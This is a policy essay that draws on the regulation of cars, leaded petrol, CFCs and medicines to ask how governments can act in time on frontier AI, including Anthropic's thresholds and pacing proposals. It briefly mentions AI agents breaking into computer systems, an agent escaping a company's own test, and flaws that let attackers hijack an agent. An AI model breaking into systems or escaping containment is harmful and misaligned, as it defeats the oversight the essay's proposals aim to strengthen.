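In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, who studied people who had survived long falls, concluded that better-designed car interiors would save lives in crashes. Carmakers and officials kept blaming drivers for more than twenty years. Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate committee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader, and Congress passed a car safety law that September.

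American road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The rate had been falling for decades before the 1966 law, and better roads and hospitals account for some of the later improvement. But the US road safety agency credits vehicle safety technology with saving about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Few Americans wore their belts until states began to require it in 1984, so most of the benefit from the rule for carmakers came only after states added one for drivers.

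Leaded petrol had the longest delay. Oil companies began adding a lead compound in the early 1920s to stop engines from knocking. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes poisonings at a New Jersey refinery in which most of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. In a speech in April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that almost every driver would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech, which came a month before a government hearing on the additive. Production soon resumed.

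By 1925, while leaded petrol was still new, Henderson had foreseen its harm quite precisely. Ignorance therefore explains little of the 48 years before the 1973 rule, although Collingridge's account of the car treats the harm as one that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), who drafted that rule, give a better explanation in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. They write that the lead industry paid for most research on lead and health and could stop scientists from publishing. Before 1970, no federal agency had clear power to protect people from environmental hazards.

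No disaster prompted the 1973 rule. President Nixon had set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, and Congress had passed a strong clean air law for it to enforce. Carmakers had settled on catalytic converters to meet other pollution limits, and lead ruins the converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol anyway. An environmental group then persuaded a court to order the EPA to decide within 30 days. Opponents had warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one that did, a small old plant.

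The share of young American children with high blood lead fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000. Bridbord and Hanson, who report this figure, are describing their own success, and lead in paint and food cans declined over the same years. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* also found a drastic fall in Utah, though two large smelters there had closed. The rule very likely worked, but it did nothing for people whose brains lead had already damaged.

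The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed the damage, since other propellants were cheap, but refrigerators and factories kept using the chemicals. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, after DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its opposition to limits.

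Countries have since ended almost all production of these chemicals. In 2018, air monitoring revealed that someone was making a banned CFC again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese officials acted. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2066. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

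### What larger collections of cases show

These cases are famous, so they are a poor sample. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked at every prescription medicine they could find that a regulator or company withdrew for safety reasons. The median delay between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Doctors now report harm sooner after launch, but earlier reports have not led to faster withdrawals. Only 43 of the 462 products left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in just one country.

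Medicines have specialist regulators with clear powers, so a delay of several years is discouraging. Reasonable doubt probably explains some of the delay, since in about 70% of cases the best evidence was reports on individual patients. A long delay can also mean that a drug was worth its risks. The longest delay in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, which covers 95 drugs linked to deaths, was 56 years for phenobarbital, a drug that doctors in many countries still prescribe for epilepsy.

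The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known collection of cases where rules came late. Its 14 cases include asbestos, for which there was a credible warning in 1898. A longer second volume, published in 2013, adds leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) list questions the case studies had to cover, such as when the first plausible warning came and how people responded. Outside experts reviewed each chapter.

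Both volumes are good evidence that warnings can go unheeded for decades. The agency concluded that, for the past health hazards covered in the 2013 volume, there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier. But we can't use the reports to estimate how often this happens, because the editors and their advisers chose the cases, mostly ones where governments had failed to act, and picked authors who had already worked on them. PreventionWeb notes that five of the stories show the benefits of a quick response.

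For the first volume, the editors invited industry to suggest cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checking 88 that critics had called false alarms against current science. They counted a case as a false alarm only if officials had acted and there was later "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the suspected risk did not exist.

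| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Science unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but that understates the error rate because 32 of the cases are still unsettled and 11 others had no rule that could have been wrong. Among the 32 cases with a clear verdict of real or false, the rate is one in eight. Hansen and Tickner also leave out the critics' most common complaint, that a rule costs too much for a risk that is real but small. Some of their verdicts are debatable too, such as counting monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, as a real risk.

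The four false alarms were a mixed group. In one, American officials had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 against a blight that did little damage that year. In another, regulators were slow to allow irradiated food. In a third, the sweetener saccharin carried a cancer warning from 1977 to 2000 because it caused tumours in rats, by a mechanism that scientists later found does not apply to people.

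The response to the fourth false alarm hurt people. After a new flu strain infected soldiers at an army base in 1976, President Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million Americans got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among the vaccinated. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. His colleagues never discussed this openly, though some thought distribution would take too long once people fell ill.

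Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid warranted precaution, but their evidence supports the narrower claim that critics' lists of baseless scares are unreliable.

### Did the 1962 drug law go too far?

Laws passed after a disaster might be too strict because frightened legislators think more about the last accident than about costs. The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case for this view in a 1973 study of the 1962 drug law. American companies introduced 233 new drugs in the five years before 1962 and 93 in the five years from 1962. Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law.

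By his estimate, as Seidman reports it, consumers saved about $100 million a year by not buying drugs that didn't work. They lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The estimated net loss was therefore $250 million to $350 million a year. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute quotes him comparing this loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on every prescription.

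One reply was that other things changed in 1962. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies everywhere, and researchers may have used up the easier discoveries. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had the same scare and the same science but looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, with estimates ranging from 1.8 to 2.3 times. That accounts for more than a third of the total increase.

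Peltzman was therefore wrong to blame the law for everything, but it was still expensive. Whether it was worth the money depends on how many useless drugs it kept off the market. Peltzman thought there had been few, because sales of new drugs didn't drop as doctors gained experience with them. That assumes doctors can tell whether a drug works. Seidman points out that they seldom can without a large controlled experiment, and the FDA's review supports him. By 1984 the agency had judged ineffective about 1,050 of some 3,400 products from before 1962, although many of the ineffective ones were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman's count left out.

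*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process* adds that without a regulator to judge trials, companies that run cheap, poor ones will outcompete those that run good ones. If so, the law gave doctors better information as well as fewer drugs. The case against the law is strongest in an emergency. Casey Mulligan, whose work the Becker Friedman Institute summarises, estimates that every six months of delay in approving Covid vaccines cost the United States about $1 trillion.

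Peltzman also studied the car safety rules and concluded that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled the benefit. Reason's *Spotlight* describes the hostile reaction from safety campaigners. Later researchers have mostly found a much smaller effect. The evidence therefore partly supports the charge of overshooting for the drug law and only weakly supports it for cars. The charge doesn't apply to leaded petrol, where the predicted ruin of the refineries never happened.

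### The cases nobody writes about

Historians study disasters more than uneventful products, so collections of cases overstate how often waiting to regulate fails. Suppose governments initially leave 100 new products unregulated. Ninety prove harmless, seven cause harm that a late rule fixes, and three do lasting damage. A historian who studies only the harmful products will find that waiting failed in three cases out of ten, when it failed in three out of 100. Those three may still outweigh the savings from waiting on the other 97, so the failure rate alone can't tell governments when to act.

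The benefits of early rules are hard to see. If a safety test stops a poisonous medicine, few people notice the deaths it prevented. Thalidomide is a rare exception because other countries sold the drug and Americans could see what they had avoided. People also remember a rule's burdens better if they bore them, while patients never learn about the drugs that companies didn't develop.

Nobody has a list of all the technologies that governments left alone, so we can't reliably calculate how often late rules catch up. Every late rule discussed in this section eventually reduced the harm, but people remember these technologies partly because a rule succeeded.

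### Conditions that go with success

It is easier to say what the successful cases had in common. The table adds AI for comparison.

| Condition | The two medicines | Cars | Leaded petrol | CFCs | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes | Rarely | From 1985 | Partly |
| Clear cause | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Confirmed in the late 1980s | Partly |
| Substitute | Yes | Yes | By the 1970s | Early for sprays, later for other uses | For some uses |
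| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For frontier models |
| Existing agency | Yes | No | From 1970 | In some countries | In some countries |
| Reversible damage | Ends with sales, but not for victims | Same | Not in children's brains | Over decades | Not for published models |

How quickly late rules arrive seems to depend most on whether the harm is visible and has a clear cause. Congress acted within about a year of the sulfanilamide deaths, and again within a year of the news about thalidomide. Lead harmed far more people, but the loss of a few IQ points is hard to see in any one child, and the industry could blame paint.

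A substitute helps a late rule catch up by changing companies' incentives. DuPont had less reason to fight the ozone treaty once it expected to sell replacements, and the catalytic converter gave carmakers a reason to want unleaded petrol. A rule is easier to enforce when there are few producers, but it can be harder to pass. For decades, for example, a handful of companies controlled most of what scientists published about lead.

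A new agency can succeed if it has legal power. Bridbord and Hanson were both in their first full-time jobs and were assigned the rule on lead largely because nobody else was free. Reversibility affects how much good a late rule does more than whether it passes. These conclusions are suggestive at best, because there are so few cases and several conditions changed at once in most of them.

### How AI rates

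An AI agent breaking into a computer system, as happened repeatedly in 2026, is much easier to notice than hiring software rejecting a good applicant. Even so, Australia's government took three months to learn of the Medicare breach. People also disagree about how serious the visible harms are. Koh and Sanguanmoo saw no significant harm as late as June 2026, while others took that summer's break-ins as a warning of worse harm to come.

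The cause of a harm is fairly clear when a developer records what its AI agents do and shares the records. It is harder to establish when a criminal uses AI for only part of an attack, or when a company's software and its managers both influenced a decision. The developer can then argue, as the lead industry did, that something else caused the harm.

Whether there is a substitute for what an AI rule restricts depends on the rule. A developer can test an agent on a closed network instead of the open internet at modest cost, and a hospital can often use an older, better-understood model. The newest abilities have no substitute. People who fear losing a race with China therefore rate AI much lower on the availability of substitutes than people who mainly want safer testing do.

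Only a few companies build frontier models. Six companies signed Trump's accord, and California's law covers only the largest developers. The small number makes inspection practical, but these companies can also lobby effectively, as they did when they delayed the June 2026 order. Inspection may not stay practical either, because the best open Chinese models are only months behind.

The EU and China have agencies with power over AI developers. The United States has an expert testing centre that needs companies' consent for access. Supporters of voluntary testing think it gets the centre better cooperation. The history of lead regulation suggests that the centre's lack of legal power matters more than any shortage of staff, since the EPA's two beginners could rely on a statute that the public health officials of 1925 didn't have.

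Reversibility varies most. Anthropic took two models offline worldwide after a single government letter, which is quicker than any recall of cars or medicines. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. In this respect, publishing a highly capable model is riskier than selling sprays with CFCs was in 1974, since governments could at least stop factories from making more. Researchers disagree about how much open models add to what a criminal could already do, and therefore about how much this irreversibility matters.

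## Can a country wait for evidence and still act in time?

Petrol and cars changed slowly, so rules on lead and car design still fitted them decades after the first warnings. AI changes faster, so a government that waits for evidence has to gather it, pass a law and hire enforcers before the technology changes so much that the rule no longer fits.

### Laws, models and users

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires AI systems to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles for themselves. People could solve all of the puzzles, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

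Few legislatures can pass a law and apply it in eight months. California's first duties took effect a year after its frontier bill was introduced, or nearly two years counting the earlier bill that the governor vetoed. In the EU, more than five years passed between the Commission proposing its law and gaining the power to fine model developers.

A puzzle score doesn't measure danger, but broader evidence suggests that AI is improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The estimate is rough, ranging from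 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. If the true figure is two, a law that takes two years to pass would have to cover four years of progress at the old rate.

AI spreads more slowly among businesses. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Yet spending has grown rapidly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some customers are probably buying far more AI than they did a year ago, and they may come to depend on it before most firms start using it.

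Different harms follow different speeds. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Harm | Speed that matters most | Time to act after a clear warning |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks out of a company's own test | Improvement inside the laboratory | Hours or days |
| Criminals get better at hacking | Release of capable models | Weeks or months |
| Software rejects good job applicants | Spread among employers | Years, though applicants suffer meanwhile |
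| Hospitals can't work without AI | Spread, then reorganisation | Years, at a rising cost |

A country can therefore wait longer for evidence on hiring software than on agents that hack. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to greet another tree. Legislatures are that slow, but officials who already have the power they need can act quickly. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline within days of their release. How fast a government can respond to a warning depends largely on what it has set up beforehand.

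### Finding out in time

If companies must report incidents, other companies can learn from them. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting scheme for the whole industry, which gives pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own errors. Flying became much safer, though nobody can say how much of that is due to the scheme.

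Reporting fails when companies stay silent or when the people who need the reports can't see them. For years the US Food and Drug Administration let some medical device makers file injury reports in a database closed to doctors and patients. Companies reported more than a million incidents there between 2016 and 2019, when the agency ended the practice. California's requirement to report serious AI incidents is less than a year old, so it's too early to know whether it prevents harm.

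Whistleblower protection helps when a company hides a problem. The law bars employers from punishing staff who report one, and the government sometimes pays those staff. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has given informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and has paid out more than $2 billion. These payouts are good evidence that protection and money bring in useful tips.

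Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law. In a country that has put off its safety rules, a reckless experiment may be legal, so an engineer who reports it may have no protection. California's frontier AI law partly closes this gap by also protecting staff who report a catastrophic danger. Employees may also stay silent for fear of losing money. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

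Government testers can look for dangers themselves. In 2025, American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, but the testers had needed the company's cooperation to find them.

Access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Tests also go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are getting harder to measure. A testing centre that stops building new tests will soon know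 little about the newest models.

### Standby powers and triggers

A standby power lets officials act in an emergency without a new law. The best recent example is the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government's letter to Anthropic did not specify the danger, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

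The power was fast and reversible, since the restrictions lasted only 18 days. Outsiders can't judge whether it prevented any harm without knowing what officials feared. The power was also blunt, because an order about foreign nationals cut off every customer. Officials who have only drastic options may use them too readily or wait too long.

A trigger removes some of that discretion. Switzerland's tax on heating fuels rises automatically if the country misses its emissions targets. Swiss voters rejected a new climate law in June 2021, but the old law still raised the tax the following January, without a new vote, because emissions in 2020 had fallen by 31% instead of the required 33%. Fuel emissions have fallen over the years, though better buildings and mild winters also helped.

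The Swiss trigger works because officials can count litres of fuel, but AI has no equally good measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but warned of drawbacks, including that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within a loss limit and still make its model much more capable.

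### Sandboxes, grace periods and sunset clauses

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a product on a limited number of real customers while officials watch and relax some rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies that entered it raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than similar companies outside. The sandbox evidently helped start-ups, but the finding doesn't show whether customers were safer or officials wrote better rules.

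Sandboxes also work poorly under a policy of waiting. A company enters a sandbox to escape rules it would otherwise have to follow. Where a government has put off its safety rules, a developer can release the product without entering one.

Grace periods give companies time to comply before a duty or its penalties begin. South Korea has adopted one for its AI fines. Grace periods work best when companies can use the time to replace equipment they would have replaced anyway. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress passed a law in 1990 that phased out single-hull tankers by 2015, starting with the oldest and largest. Owners replaced ships as they aged, and the schedule largely held.

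Governments often extend grace periods. Under a 2017 European law, makers of older medical devices had until 2024 to get new safety certificates. Too few organisations could issue them, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadline to as late as 2028. The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties for much the same reason. A government that wants to keep its deadline has to use the grace period to hire supervisors and finish standards. Otherwise, companies will have a good excuse for not complying when it ends.

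A sunset clause forces supporters of a rule or power to find the votes to renew it. In 2015 the law that American spies had used to collect phone records in bulk was due to expire. Congress renewed most of it only after agreeing to end the bulk collection, a change that critics had failed to win when the law was not about to expire.

A sunset clause can also end a useful safety rule. The US federal programme that protected high-risk chemical plants against terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because one senator blocked a quick vote to extend it, although the House had approved the extension almost unanimously. Sunset clauses are therefore safer for powers that officials might abuse than for duties that prevent rare disasters, unless the legislature reliably votes on renewal in time.

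### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build many of these tools now and decide later whether to regulate more heavily. They assume that AI might transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that institutions take a long time to build. They warn that if governments start only once the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

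Winter and Bullock's programme includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection, secure channels for sharing information with allies, and testing before release. Officials could update legal definitions without a new statute, which would help with problems like the EU's compute threshold. Most economic arguments about option value are about keeping a technology easy to change. Winter and Bullock apply the idea to the state, which they argue should stay able to act in many different futures.

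They say these measures would place only negligible burdens on companies, with the main cost falling on taxpayers. That is plausible for reporting and whistleblower protection, but their list also includes mandatory government testing, which could delay a release for weeks. They also argue that, with so much at stake, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth the expense. That argument would justify much heavier rules too, so it gives governments no reason to stop at building capacity.

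Supporters of permissionless innovation have reason to distrust the proposal. Adam Thierer expected officials to turn even the voluntary tests of June 2026 into wider control, and a larger agency with flexible definitions could do so more easily. People who want early rules can object that building capacity doesn't oblige anyone to act. The Federal Trade Commission had evidence and experts when it asked Congress for a privacy law in 2000, but it never got one. A testing centre could likewise find a serious danger and then wait years for permission to act on it.

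### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive published on November 30, proposes legislation with five elements. The plan would put duties on developers immediately.

| Element | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks whenever a company starts to train or internally use a new frontier model; disclose serious incidents |
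| Outside testing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the same access as employees have |
| Waiting period | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Power to block training or use if safety falls behind capability |

The waiting period is the newest idea. Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model on March 1. It could sell the model once it passed its tests, but couldn't use it to make the next one more capable until May or June. Outsiders could study the model during that time, and an agency could extend the wait. The rule applies to the use of AI to build more capable AI, which is probably the fastest-moving part of AI development and which a limit on users doesn't cover.

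Amodei also wants the law to set mainly minimum standards that states could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points but thinks Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate.

The AI Futures Project models how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland (2026), who works there, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that if the waiting period rule began in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are highly uncertain. A few months is enough for officials to test a model and use a power they already have, but a legislature is unlikely to pass a new law in that time. The wait is therefore most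 useful in a country that has the other tools in place.

Lifland's estimates also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by making many modest upgrades. To prevent this, the agency would have to count those upgrades together.

Many critics on the safety side want much more. Lifland supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, but would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. He also wants to pause that research as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

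Conservatives have other doubts. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from them. Suspicion extends beyond the right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay in September by arguing that the industry should not police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

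The charge of self-interest fits some parts of the plan better than others. Unless the law exempts small developers, tests and evaluators cost them proportionately more. The waiting period mostly restrains whoever has the strongest model and gives rivals a few months to catch up. Anthropic could still gain if the waiting period slowed every competitor while Anthropic sold its existing models. Congress can weigh these effects without deciding what Amodei's motives are.

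### Do triggers hold when they bind?

Legislators can rewrite a trigger before it forces painful measures. In 1985 Congress passed a law to cut spending automatically if the budget deficit exceeded yearly targets. It relaxed the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when very large cuts were due. The Swiss fuel tax rose in modest steps, which is probably one reason it survived. A trigger that shuts down an industry overnight gives everyone in that industry a reason to seek the trigger's repeal.

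Companies find it even easier to change their own triggers. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A serious argument for doing so is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same pressure and asks the US government to support tools for slowing down together. But the argument was just as good in 2023, and anyone who relied on the promise learned that the company could withdraw it if it changed its mind.

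*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold Anthropic kept for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Counting expectations is sensible because test results show an acceleration only after it has happened.

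For months, outsiders had trouble telling how close Anthropic was to the threshold. In May, METR judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view.

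Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, based on what it expected from future models. It deserves some credit for not continuing to dispute the exact figures. But it made the declaration in a filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, while its safety policy carries no similar penalty. That may be why Anthropic was more forthcoming in the filing, and it suggests that companies would write franker safety reports if the law punished misleading ones.

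When the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy calls for closer records of AI development, security research, tests of its models' alignment and further risk reports, but it does not stop any training. The policy describes stricter steps as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing the same way, as saying that it would accept embedded evaluators but that anything more had to apply to everyone. Anthropic does meet some less demanding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early.

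By the end of November, Anthropic had gone a little further than Mowshowitz expected. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while other research continued. Delaying one training run has little effect if researchers keep improving everything else. Lifland's model suggests that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

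Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if it kept this up while AI research sped up, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and most white-collar automation by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and no law prevents the company from ending it if a competitor pulls ahead.
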